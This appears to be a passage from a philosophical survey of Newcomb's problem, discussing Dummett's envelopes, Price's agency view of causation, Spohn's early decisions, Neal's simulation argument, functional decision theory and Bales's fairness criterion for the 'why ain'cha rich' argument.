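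### Dummett's envelopes

In 1954 the philosopher Michael Dummett asked whether it could ever make sense to do something in order to bring about an earlier event. He imagined finding that an envelope never contained a bill if he said "Click!" before opening it. In his example, he keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to go on saying "Click!". An opponent could object that the envelope already either contains a bill or doesn't, so saying the word is either useless or unnecessary. Dummett answered that saying it might have prevented anyone from sending him a bill the day before, so it would not have to turn a bill already in the envelope into a letter from a friend.

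Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, turn this into a version of Newcomb's problem by supposing that each "Click!" costs Dummett twopence. Whatever is in the envelope, he would be twopence better off if he kept quiet. But as long as his bills used to average more than twopence per envelope, the habit makes him richer.

Dummett's advice stayed the same, although his terminology changed. In 1954 he held that a cause starts a process leading to its effect, so he called the link between the word and the missing bill only "quasi-causal". By 1964 he was writing about backward causation. In the 1980s he defended one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and said that the question was whether there is any sense in doing the thing, not whether a relation is rightly called causal.

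Dummett's example supports one-boxing less than it seems to, because he stipulated that the absence of bills has no ordinary explanation. In Newcomb's problem, the full boxes usually do have an ordinary explanation, since whatever the predictor noticed about the agent also shaped her choice. If Dummett learned that he felt like saying "Click!" only in the weeks after he had paid off his debts, he would have much less reason to spend twopence on saying it.

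### Price and Liu's dilemma

Suppose one person thinks that declining the $1,000 causes the million to be in the box, and another denies it. A follower of CDT can't work out what to do until she knows which of them is right. Price and Liu ask how she could find out, and argue that she faces a dilemma.

She could be an *objectivist* and apply a test for causation that doesn't mention rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. She then has to explain why a rational choice should always respect that rule, since Dummett's habit breaks it and still seems worth twopence.

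Or she could be a *subjectivist* and hold that one thing causes another if and only if it makes sense to do the first for the sake of the second. She then can't argue that she should take both boxes *because* her choice doesn't cause the contents. She would have to know whether one-boxing is rational before she could say what it causes. Price and Liu expect her to settle this as an evidentialist would, since judging it by causal effects would be circular. By that standard one-boxing is rational, so declining the $1,000 counts as a cause of the million, and CDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

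Price and Liu favour subjectivism. They allow that a subjectivist might prefer to keep the ordinary use of "cause" and say that CDT has exceptions, as Dummett's 1954 terminology would suggest. They regard this as a choice of words, because the advice is to one-box either way.

### Causation from the agent's point of view

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) had already developed a subjectivist account of causation, which he calls "EviCausalism". On this account, B causally depends on A if an expert advising an agent who is deliberating about A would tell her to give B a different probability on the assumption that she does A. This changes the analysis of causation but not the time of the decision.

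The view also applies to Ruth, who took both boxes and found the opaque one empty. Price can say that she would have found a million if she had one-boxed, and can regard this as an ordinary causal counterfactual. Horgan accepted the same conditional but called it backtracking. Price also denies two-boxers' usual reply to the "why ain'cha rich" argument, which is that one-boxers would have been $1,000 richer if they had taken both boxes.

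James Joyce has objected that in a Newcomb problem, by definition, the agent believes her act will not affect the prediction. Price replies that this is a point about terminology, since the agent still has to decide how many boxes to take, whatever we call the problem.

A more serious worry is that Susan, in the smoking lesion case, might now count as causing herself not to have the lesion by not smoking. Price avoids this with a test that imagines assigning people to the two options at random. If the good outcome would still accompany one option more often than the other, the agent should treat her choice as relevant to it. People randomly assigned not to smoke would have the lesion as often as anyone else, so Susan may smoke.

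The test gives different results for different predictors. Neal's experimenter, who sorted people into two categories, was 77% accurate. If coin flips assign the choices, the one-boxers and the two-boxers will contain the same mix of categories, and about 31% of the opaque boxes will be full in each group. A seer who can foresee how the coins will land will be as accurate as before.

| | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
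|---|---|---|
| **Neal's experimenter, people choose for themselves** | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| **Neal's experimenter, coins assign the choices** | $311,000 | $312,000 |
| **Seer who is 99% accurate, coins assign the choices** | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Price accepts that realistic predictors would fail to foresee random choices, and that an evidentialist facing such a predictor should therefore take both boxes. So even on the agency view, the choice causes the contents of the box only if the predictor has something like a view of the future. The predictor in Neal's version of the problem has no such view, so the box is still excluded.

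Other evidentialists may wonder why the agent should reason as if a coin had chosen for her. Price answers that a deliberating agent has a special authority over her own act. If she knew of some earlier fact that was supposedly correlated with one option, she could take the other. But a participant who doesn't know her category knows of no such fact to act against, and her choice still seems to be evidence about the box. Price would have to persuade her to ignore that evidence.

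The same thought limits claims about influencing the past. Dummett held that a person can coherently believe she is bringing about a past event only if she thinks she can't find out whether it happened before she acts. Otherwise she could check and then act to break the supposed connection. An agent who could look inside the opaque box might see the million and take both boxes. The rules forbid her to look, but it would be odd for her power over the contents to depend on that rule.

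### Can an objectivist explain why causes matter?

Price supports the demand for an explanation by comparing causation with *chance*, or objective probability. Lewis held that a person's credence should normally match the chances she knows about, but he allowed an exception for someone with a trustworthy crystal ball. If the ball shows that a fair coin will land tails, she shouldn't bet on heads at even odds just because the coin is fair. Price thinks Lewis made a mistake about causation similar to betting on heads in this case when he took both boxes in spite of the evidence.

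In one of Price's cases, a correct bet on heads pays $100 and a correct bet on tails pays $50. The coin is fair, but Satan, who can see the future, says that it lands tails 99% of the time when the agent bets. Going by the coin's chances, she expects $50 from betting on heads and $25 from betting on tails. Going by Satan's tip, she expects $1 from heads and $49.50 from tails. Price thinks she should obviously bet on tails. In a second case, an opaque box contains a million dollars only if the coin lands tails. Satan says that the coin nearly always lands tails for people who one-box and heads for people who two-box. Price argues that anyone who listens to Satan in the first case should also listen in the second, and one-box.

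Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, reply that a follower of CDT could ignore Satan in both cases. She would bet on heads, lose nearly every time, and say that the winnings were reserved for the irrational. They think she would look absurd without being irrational, and that one-boxers also look absurd when they leave $1,000 behind.

She doesn't have to go that far. If she is certain to bet, Satan's tip in the first case gives her a credence of 0.99 that the coin will land tails *whichever way she bets*, so CDT recommends tails. In the second case, the tip links the coin to her choice, and CDT uses the same probability of a full box for both options. She can therefore let a crystal ball correct her beliefs about a coin without thinking that she influences the coin, and Lewis's views on chance and on Newcomb's problem are consistent.

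That still doesn't explain why causes should govern choice. An objectivist who relies only on the order of events in time has no good explanation, but she can use random assignment as her test instead. By this test, A influences B if B would still vary with A when a random device determined A. The test doesn't use the notion of rationality, and its relevance to choice is easy to see because it removes correlations that exist only because different kinds of people do different things.

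Dummett could apply this test by tossing a coin before he opens each envelope to decide whether to say "Click!" If he never finds bills after saying it but often does when he keeps quiet, the word passes the test, and a follower of CDT can pay the twopence. If he finds bills equally often either way, Price would also tell him not to pay. The objectivist does have to give up the rule that causes never come after their effects, and she has to one-box if she meets a seer. An evidentialist can still ask why she should care about coin tosses that never took place, but Price can't press this objection because he proposed the same test.

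Subjectivism doesn't by itself support one-boxing either. A two-boxer can defend her choice without mentioning causes, by appealing to the friend who has seen inside the opaque box and would advise taking both. If this argument is good, two-boxing is rational, and by the subjectivist's own standard declining the $1,000 does not cause the million to be there. Evidentialists reject the argument, so the subjectivist has to settle the old dispute about rationality before she can say anything about causes.

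### Deciding before the prediction

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, accepts the ordinary notion of causation but places the decision at a different time. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that defenders of a theory of rationality should not have to complain that irrational people get the rewards.

His argument starts from Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight tonight that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours, and the reward doesn't depend on whether you actually drink it. At noon you will have no reason to drink, and if you foresee this, it is hard to see how you could intend to.

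Spohn answers that a real decision before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Together these effects are worth having, since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. So you should decide to drink, and then drink at noon without reconsidering.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. The decision is a state of mind, distinct from the act of taking the boxes, and it causes both the prediction and the act. If the predictor is 99% accurate about such decisions, CDT gives the decisions the same scores that EDT gives the acts, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Spohn also draws a simpler graph without the decision, in which an arrow runs from the act back to the prediction. He explains that this arrow means the act and the prediction have a common cause, not that there is backward causation.

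The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but the agent in Newcomb's problem may not hear the rules until the predictor has filled the box. Spohn suggests that the agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. People have many beliefs about things they have never considered, such as whether there are polar bears in Africa, and perhaps they also have commitments about choices they have never considered. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

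Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to repair it by treating a decision as a process that has begun by the time of the interview with the predictor and ends when the agent takes the boxes. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, but a golfer who plans to skip it will hit the ball badly, even if she reasons that the shot is already good or bad by then and that she may as well spare her injured shoulder. In the same way, they argue, an agent who plans to take the $1,000 at the end will look like a two-boxer to the predictor at the start.

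Neal's objection to both accounts is that people can reconsider. Someone may walk into the second room with one view, think again with pencil and paper, and come out with the opposite view. Spohn partially answers this with the example of a woman who sincerely promises to marry and changes her mind two weeks later. An outsider might say she decided twice, but when she made the promise she couldn't have expected to decide again, or it would not have been a real decision. This is plausible about promises, but it doesn't show that somebody who had never heard of the boxes had already decided how many to take. That person's earlier state is better called a disposition, which the standard graph already includes.

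One of Spohn's own examples shows how little the earlier cause helps a person who is already in front of the boxes. He imagines that the *desire* to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking, and concludes that a rational person should neither have the desire nor smoke. But a person who already has the desire gains nothing by not smoking.

The golf swing has the same limitation. If a sudden noise stopped the golfer just after a perfect stroke, the ball would still fly the same way. Viger and colleagues reply that a contestant can't exploit this, because a good predictor will foresee last-minute changes of mind. That explains why people who switch usually find the box empty, but it doesn't mean that switching empties it. They accept that the final choice doesn't cause the million to be there, and they say that a friend who replaced a sick contestant at the last moment should take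 both boxes, because nobody had predicted the friend's choice.

Whether the decision causally influences the contents of the opaque box therefore depends on what counts as the decision. An early commitment, or a process that includes one, does influence them, but a choice the agent makes after the predictor has finished does not.

### If the agent might be the simulation

Neal favours two-boxing against predictors who rely on statistics, but thinks an almost perfect predictor would need a different method. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether their pencil breaks mid-calculation. The predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail, along with the room around her, to foresee these choices. Neal assumes *functionalism*, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work and not on what they are made of. The simulation would then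 be conscious and have experiences just like the real participant's.

An agent who knows that the predictor simulates her can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is real, the predictor has already put the million in the box or left it out. If she is the simulation, her choice will cause the predictor to put the million in or leave it out. The table shows how much the real participant receives.

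| | She is real, and the simulation one-boxed | She is real, and the simulation two-boxed | She is the simulation, and the real participant will one-box | She is the simulation, and the real participant will two-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is $1,000 better in the first two columns, and one-boxing is $1,000,000 better in the last two, so neither option dominates. Let p be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she wants the real participant to do well. The causal score of one-boxing then exceeds that of two-boxing by

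p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000.

Neal sets p at one half, which gives one-boxing an advantage of $499,500. If she also thinks that her counterpart is equally likely to take one box or two, the full scores are

U(one-boxing) = ½ × $500,000 + ½ × $1,000,500 = $750,250

U(two-boxing) = ½ × $501,000 + ½ × $500 = $250,750.

CDT recommends one-boxing whenever p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Even someone who puts p at only 0.01 because they doubt that simulations can be conscious should one-box, with an expected gain of $9,010 over two-boxing.

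This argument changes the causal facts of the story but keeps the ordinary analysis of causation. The agent's choice now has a probability p of determining what goes into the box. The argument doesn't assume that the agent and her simulation must choose alike, whereas arguments from subjunctive dependence rely on their choices being outputs of the same function. Neal describes a predictor who runs three simulations and follows the majority. The real participant does best, by about eight cents, if she and all her copies use a random device to one-box with a probability of about 0.9998, so that they occasionally choose differently.

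A two-boxer may resist by denying that the simulation would be conscious. She would then know that she is real, and Neal would agree that she should take both boxes. She may also object that this isn't Newcomb's problem, because the agent is supposed to know that the box is already filled. Neal accepts that one could rule out the case for this reason, but thinks that near-perfect prediction would then be impossible in Newcomb's problem.

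She may also point out that a simulation can't spend any money, and that the predictor will presumably switch it off once it has chosen. If the agent wouldn't care about the real participant if she were a simulation, she should choose as though she were real, and CDT again recommends two-boxing. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real participant's and the agent is never sure which of the two she is. But the problem is usually stated without specifying whose money the agent cares about.

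The simulation argument also depends on the participant not knowing whether she is real or simulated. The real participant's choice never affects what is in the opaque box. If she could become certain that she was the real one, p would fall to zero, and under CDT she should take both boxes.

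## Difference making through a shared decision procedure

An agent who is certain that she is the real participant can still notice that a good simulation of her will reason just as she does. If her reasoning ends in one-boxing, so did the simulation's, and the box is full. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base the theory of choice in *Functional Decision Theory* on this idea. They accept that her act doesn't cause the box's contents, but hold that her act and the prediction both depend on the output of one decision procedure, and that she should take this into account when she chooses.

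### Two calculators

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe add 6,288 and 1,048. Both display 7,336, although neither has any effect on the other. If the sum came to something else, both displays would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. (A function is a rule that gives one output for each input, as addition gives 7,336 for this pair of numbers.)

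The two calculators could match without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, but aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would also build calculators that display 7,336.

Correlation is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. What a scribe in Paris copies from the display depends causally on the display and also depends on the sum.

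The functional analysis of difference making follows from this. A decision makes a difference to something if that thing would have been different had the agent's decision procedure produced a different output.

### Twins who must choose alike

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce their theory with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

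A follower of CDT defects because she can't affect her twin's choice. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and leave with $1,000 each. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) asks how the reasoning that she and her twin share should conclude. She and her twin both cooperate.

The connection is tightest when the twins are two copies of a deterministic AI program in identical simulated rooms, too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. Each room has a whiteboard. If one copy wants certain words to appear on the other's board, it only has to write them on its own. Whatever it does, it can't make the two boards differ. Some philosophers conclude that each copy *controls* what the other writes without causing it.

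This kind of control is unusual because it runs equally in both directions, whereas a driver controls her car without the car controlling her. Still, a copy that defects because defecting pays $1,000 more "whatever the other does" includes in its comparison two impossible outcomes, in which the copies choose differently. A defender of CDT has to explain why those outcomes should affect the choice.

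### How functional decision theory scores the options

In the standard causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition leads to both her act and the prediction. The graph for FDT has the same shape, but the output of her decision function takes the place of the disposition. Followers of CDT imagine an intervention on the act, whereas followers of FDT imagine one on the function's output. The score of an option A is

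F(A) = Σ P(O | do(output = A)) × value(O),

where O again runs over the possible outcomes. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The agent sets the output to one-boxing. She then takes one box, and the predictor, who modelled the same function, has foreseen this with a probability of 0.99. The score is $990,000.
2. She sets the output to two-boxing. The probability of a full box is now 0.01, and the score is $11,000.
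3. She compares the scores and takes one box.

The contents of the box count because they depend on the output of her decision procedure. The calculation is the same as in EDT, but she does not treat her act as evidence.

By the end of this calculation, she knows that she will one-box and that the box is almost certainly full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still should not take the extra $1,000, because to evaluate two-boxing she must again imagine a different output, and therefore a different prediction. They reject the dominance argument for the same reason, since it holds the prediction fixed while the act varies. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 when the sum is still 7,336.

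A two-boxer needn't find this absurd, because calculators sometimes malfunction and a cosmic ray could produce that display. She can say she is asking what would happen if her act, and nothing earlier, were different. The calculator comparison explains how followers of FDT evaluate their options, but it doesn't prove that everyone must evaluate them that way.

### Changing an outcome and determining it

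In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) had already answered the worry that an agent can do nothing about a function's output because that output is as fixed as any sum. Timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, also treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation.

The answer uses Martin Gardner's variant of Newcomb's problem. The second box is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large whole number on it. The agent wins the million if the number is prime, but she cannot test whether it is. The predictor wrote down a prime if and only if it expected her to take that box alone. Gardner remarked that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime.

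Yudkowsky agrees, but points out that the agent can't change her own decision either. Something changes when it is in different states at different times, like an egg that is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight. A decision at a particular moment has only one value, and so does the future. On this view, people never change the future, but their decisions *determine* it, even if everything was settled long ago. Yudkowsky therefore wants decision theorists to ask what a decision determines instead of what it changes.

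This is a good reply to anyone who argues that the box can't depend on the choice just because its contents are already fixed. If the world is deterministic, tomorrow's breakfast is fixed too, and people still have reason to think about what to eat. But the reply doesn't show that the agent determines what is in the box. In Gardner's variant, she doesn't determine whether a given number is prime. At most, she determines which number the predictor wrote down, and two-boxers deny even that.

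Yudkowsky also suggests a test in which a habitual one-boxer takes both boxes once, out of curiosity. She would probably find the opaque box empty, as timeless decision theory predicts. A follower of CDT would propose a different test, in which some outside force that the predictor could not foresee presses the button for her. Each test supports its proposer's theory. The second test is the intervention from the causal analysis, so choosing between the tests raises the original disagreement again.

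### A lesion that models nobody

The functional and evidential analyses disagree about the smoking lesion. Unlike a prediction, the lesion doesn't result from reasoning about what Susan will do. A different output from her decision procedure would not have changed whether she had the lesion, so her decision makes no difference to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares work this out for a version in which the lesion makes people enjoy smoking and Susan can't tell whether she enjoys it. Let p be her credence that she has the lesion. Susan is evaluating the function that people with the lesion run, so that function controls her act only with probability p. Changing its output from "refrain" to "smoke" doesn't change her chance of cancer and adds p × $1,000 to the score, so she should smoke.

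They admit that the case is contrived, since few people are so ignorant of their own desires. They add that it is unfair to EDT, because nobody would smoke in a population of EDT followers, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. The case is therefore weak evidence against EDT as a theory of choice, especially since evidentialists also have the tickle defence. It still separates the two analyses of difference making, because Susan's choice makes a difference to the lesion on the evidential analysis until her self-knowledge screens it off, but never does on the functional analysis.

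One-boxers can use this to answer Nozick, who asked what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the case of the scholar whose father may have carried a fatal gene. The difference is that only the predictor models the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky supports the distinction by arguing that a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to take one box before the prediction, but would see no point in binding herself to avoid an activity that is only a symptom of a gene.

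The distinction is real, but a two-boxer can explain it without subjunctive dependence. An early promise causes the predictor to fill the box, but no promise can change a person's genes. The two-boxer can still think that a promise she never made gives her no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

### A box she can see into

The two analyses disagree in the opposite direction when both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put in the million if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box. The agent sees the million.

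As in Viewcomb, on the evidential analysis her decision makes no difference to the box's contents once she has looked, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. A follower of FDT asks what would follow from each output her function could give *for the input "full box"*. We assume that she would take both boxes if she saw an empty one, and that the predictor is 99% accurate.

| Output on seeing a full box | Calculation | Score |
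|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| **Two-boxing** | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |

She leaves the $1,000 behind. On the functional analysis, her decision makes a difference to whether the million is there, even while she is looking at it.

An advantage of this result is that, unlike on the evidential analysis, she keeps her influence over the box after looking inside, and she has no reason to pay to stay ignorant. The disadvantage is that the calculation values two-boxing at only $11,000 because it treats the box as 99% likely to be empty, even though she can see that it is full. The million would not vanish if she took both boxes now. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who act on this thought nearly always face an empty box. This repeats the "why ain'cha rich" argument, so it won't persuade anyone who rejected that argument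 when the box was opaque.

### What these authors mean by a fair problem

Two-boxers often compare the predictor to an eccentric who gives a million dollars to anyone who believes that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers by defining a class of problems in which no such favouritism occurs. In a *decision-determined problem*, the payoffs depend on the kind of decision an agent makes and on no other property of the agent. The payoffs may involve chance, but each decision must give every agent the same odds. In the narrower class of *action-determined problems*, only the agent's act matters, and CDT does as well as any theory. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined because its payoffs also depend on a prediction.

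In a decision-determined problem, no other kind of agent can systematically do better than one who knows the odds that go with each decision and always makes the decision with the best odds. This follows from the definition of a decision-determined problem, and Yudkowsky does not infer from it that such an agent is rational. He claims only that followers of CDT would wish to be like her if they expected to face such problems.

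To show that these problems are not artificial, Yudkowsky uses Derek Parfit's story of a traveller stranded in the desert. Rescuing the traveller would cost a selfish driver $20 in food and petrol, and the driver will do it only in return for $100 afterwards. The traveller can't lie convincingly and knows that, once home, he would see no reason to pay, so the driver leaves him there. The driver does this to avoid losing money, not to reward irrationality.

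Yudkowsky and Soares later call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A problem in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT would be unfair. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the payoff doesn't depend on why the agent takes one box. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, judged by an agent's average gain if she faced the problem repeatedly.

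Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their definition of fairness needs work. Suppose Fiona follows FDT, and somebody punishes everyone who acts as a copy of her would. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet Fiona can never escape it. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare her result with that of a CDT follower who has to act differently from a copy of *himself*, but they have no general method for constructing such counterparts. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Yudkowsky and Soares do define it, but their claim that FDT is superior also relies on their unfinished definition of fairness.

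#### Fair problems and fair comparisons

A fair problem in this sense must have rules that attach the same payoffs to the same decisions for everyone. This differs from a fair comparison in Bales's sense, which requires the circumstances of the particular people being compared to match apart from their decisions and what those decisions make a difference to.

The fairness of a problem does not determine whether a comparison within it is fair. Coin Toss is a fair problem because it has the same rules for everybody, but comparing Dudley's fortunes with Watson's is unfair in a month when Dudley's box holds a check and Watson's holds an invoice. The hair-colour case is an unfair problem because the payoffs depend on hair colour as well as on the button, but it is still fair to compare blondes with other blondes.

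Even if Newcomb's problem is fair, it doesn't follow that the comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers is. Two-boxers may not grant that the problem is fair, because the definition requires the outcome to depend *only* on the agent's behaviour. If dependence is causal, the outcome also depends on what the predictor did beforehand. The problem meets the definition if the prediction also counts as depending on the agent's behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

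### If the function had given a different output

FDT asks the agent to imagine something impossible, as Topper (2020) explains in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. Let f be a deterministic decision function and x the problem it faces. If the best action is b, an optimal function gives f(x) = b. But to find out that b is best, the agent has to consider what would happen if f(x) were a different action, c, and f(x) could no more be c than 6,288 + 1,048 could be 3,159.

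Ordinary logic doesn't help here, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the sum were both 7,336 and 3,159, subtracting one from the other would give 4,177 = 0, and dividing by 4,177 would give 1 = 0. A box with one million dollars would then hold the same amount as an empty box. On the usual account of counterfactuals, every conditional with an impossible "if" clause is true, so it would be true both that the box would have been empty if the function had recommended two-boxing and that it would have been full.

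Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory theory of such conditionals and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They avoid the problem in their calculations by starting with a graph that already shows what depends on the function's output. They also note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. Such reasoning makes sense when nobody knows the answer, but it less clearly helps an agent who has worked out that her function recommends one-boxing and must still consider what would follow if it didn't.

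Their other reply is that CDT has a similar problem. In a deterministic world, the agent can perform only one act, yet followers of CDT imagine her performing others. Topper likewise thinks that any optimal decision procedure must somehow deal with impossible options. But an act that the laws and the past rule out is still logically possible, whereas a false sum is not. Philosophers also have detailed theories of what would follow from such an act, including Lewis's theory of small miracles. FDT therefore has the harder task, though not necessarily a hopeless one.

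### What counts as running the same function

Even with a theory of these conditionals, the agent would need to know which processes in the world depend on her function. This can be unclear even in the seemingly easy case of the calculators. If one can hold eight digits and the other ten, they give the same answer for 6,288 + 1,048 but different answers for sums longer than eight digits, so they compute different functions overall.

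The relevant similarity between two calculators has to lie in how they produce their output. Agreement on the present input is not enough, because a broken calculator whose display is stuck at 7,336 also agrees on this input, and it would have displayed 7,336 whatever the sum was. But calculators of different designs reach the same output by different steps.

The twins raise the same difficulty. If one wears a red hat and the other a blue one, they will presumably still choose alike. But if a light tells only one of them that the other has already chosen, she may think that her choice no longer matters, and the twins may choose differently. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that imperfections in a predictor's model weaken the dependence without eliminating it. Their graph has a variable for whether the predictor was accurate, which settles the probabilities once we know that the predictor models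 the agent's function. But they regard learning what depends on what, from observation and experiment, as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

It is hard to see what experiment could test whether the output of a shared decision procedure makes a difference to the opaque box. Researchers can test a drug by assigning it at random, but nobody can assign a new output to a mathematical function. An experimenter could give people different decision procedures before the predictor examines them, but that would only measure the causal influence of having a procedure, which followers of CDT already accept.

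### Predictors who sort people into categories

Neal argues that realistic predictors pose a problem for FDT. An experimenter who forecasts choices from birthplace, height and education doesn't model anybody's reasoning. If FDT therefore recommends two-boxing, its followers will end up poorer than one-boxers, and the "why ain'cha rich" argument will count against FDT as much as against CDT.

Alternatively, FDT might recommend one-boxing because the experimenter learned from earlier participants, who also had decision functions. The agent would then have to imagine that all those people had chosen differently too. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

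The better option for a defender of FDT is to two-box and deny that the problem is fair. In Neal's example with two categories, everyone in the first category has a 13.9% chance of a full box, whatever she chooses. The payoffs depend on her category as well as her decision, so poor results there don't count against FDT by its own standard of fairness. The difficulty with this reply is that a predictor who sorts people into categories and one who models their reasoning could have the same record of success. On the functional analysis, the agent makes a difference to the box only if the predictor models her reasoning, and the usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which kind of predictor she faces.

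Neal also thinks FDT is unnecessary when the predictor's model is extremely accurate. The model would then be a conscious simulation, and CDT would recommend one-boxing because the agent might be that simulation. Neal isn't sure whether any predictor's model could be too detailed to be a set of categories but not detailed enough to be conscious.

Some predictors probably forecast the agent's choice without creating a second mind. A predictor who knows that the agent follows CDT can work through the dominance argument on paper and forecast two-boxing. The agent will later go through the same argument herself, much as two people can add up the same bill. With a predictor like this, CDT recommends two-boxing and FDT recommends one-boxing, and the agent can't appeal to the possibility that she is a simulation.

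## What each analysis implies for the fairness criterion

One-boxers and two-boxers usually face different opaque boxes, so Bales's criterion rules out comparing their winnings unless exception (b) covers this difference. The exception covers it only if the agents' decisions make a difference to what is in the box.

### Two comparisons of the same winnings

The table shows what each group wins on average when the predictor is 99% accurate, and what the same people would have won from the same boxes if they had chosen the other way.

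| | By taking one box | By taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxers (99% of boxes full)** | $990,000 (actual) | $991,000 |
| **Two-boxers (1% of boxes full)** | $10,000 | $11,000 (actual) |

The hypothetical figures are 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000 for the one-boxers and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 for the two-boxers.

*Causal fairness* is the fairness criterion with difference making understood as causal influence. Nobody's choice influences the opaque box's contents, so exception (b) doesn't apply to them, and a fair comparison must be between the two choices within a row. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each row. *Evidential fairness* instead understands difference making as evidence. Your choice is evidence about the contents, so exception (b) applies to them. Comparing the two actual averages is therefore fair, and one-boxers average $979,000 more. Gallow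 has a one-boxer and a two-boxer argue over the same two comparisons.

The usual defence of two-boxers applies causal fairness. According to this *opportunity defence*, two-boxers are poorer because nobody offered them the million. As Lewis puts it, they never had any choice about whether to have a million. The people in the lower row would have averaged only $11,000 even if they had all chosen perfectly.

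Half of the figures in the table are for choices that nobody made, but a causally fair comparison can also use real people. Suppose there are 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers, and the predictor errs once in each group. Of the 100 people with full boxes, 99 took one box and got $1,000,000, and one took both and got $1,001,000. Of the 100 people with empty boxes, one took only that box and got nothing, and 99 took both and got $1,000. The comparison depends on the two people the predictor got wrong. If the predictor were perfect, two-boxers could appeal only to what somebody *would* have won.

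### Which comparison each analysis allows

Standard counterfactuals lead to the same comparison as causation. The backtracking reading makes it fair to compare all one-boxers with all two-boxers. The functional reading does too, but only if the predictor models the agents' reasoning.

The next table adds two variants of the problem. "Everyone" means that comparing all one-boxers with all two-boxers is fair, and "same contents" means that the comparison is fair only if the two groups' boxes were full equally often.

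| Reading of "makes a difference" | Predictor models the agent's reasoning | Predictor sorts people into categories | Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor models the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal, or standard counterfactual** | Same contents | Same contents | Same contents |
| **Backtracking** | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| **Evidential** | Everyone | Everyone, if they don't know their categories | Same contents |
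| **Functional** | Everyone | Same contents | Everyone |

(If the choice causes the contents after all, as Price thinks it does with a predictor who sees the future, causal fairness also allows a comparison of everyone.)

The last column is awkward for evidentialists. With transparent boxes, followers of FDT usually see a million dollars and followers of EDT usually see an empty box, so followers of FDT can ask evidentialists why they aren't rich. An evidentialist will answer that the comparison is unfair because she never had a million in front of her. This is the opportunity defence, which she rejects when a two-boxer uses it about an opaque box. She can consistently use it herself and reject it there, because she knew what was in her box and the two-boxer didn't, but she can't dismiss the defence as just an excuse for being poor.

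The backtracking reading has a stranger consequence in that column. Craig considers someone who has resolved to take one box and then sees a million dollars in it. Because the predictor is God, Craig concludes that if this person took both boxes, the million would turn out to have been a hallucination or otherwise unreal. Few people looking at a million dollars would accept that their next choice makes a difference to whether it is real.

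### Bales's deadlock argument

Bales concludes that the "why ain'cha rich" argument leads to deadlock, meaning it can persuade only people who already accept its conclusion.

1. The winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers reflect how rationally they chose only if the comparison meets the fairness criterion.
2. If difference making is causal, the comparison fails, because the groups' boxes differ and nobody's choice influenced them. The argument therefore needs a non-causal reading.
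3. What a person rationally ought to do depends on the difference her decisions make. Anyone who thinks that decisions make a difference to things they don't influence has therefore in effect given up CDT.
4. So the argument works against CDT only for someone who has already rejected it.

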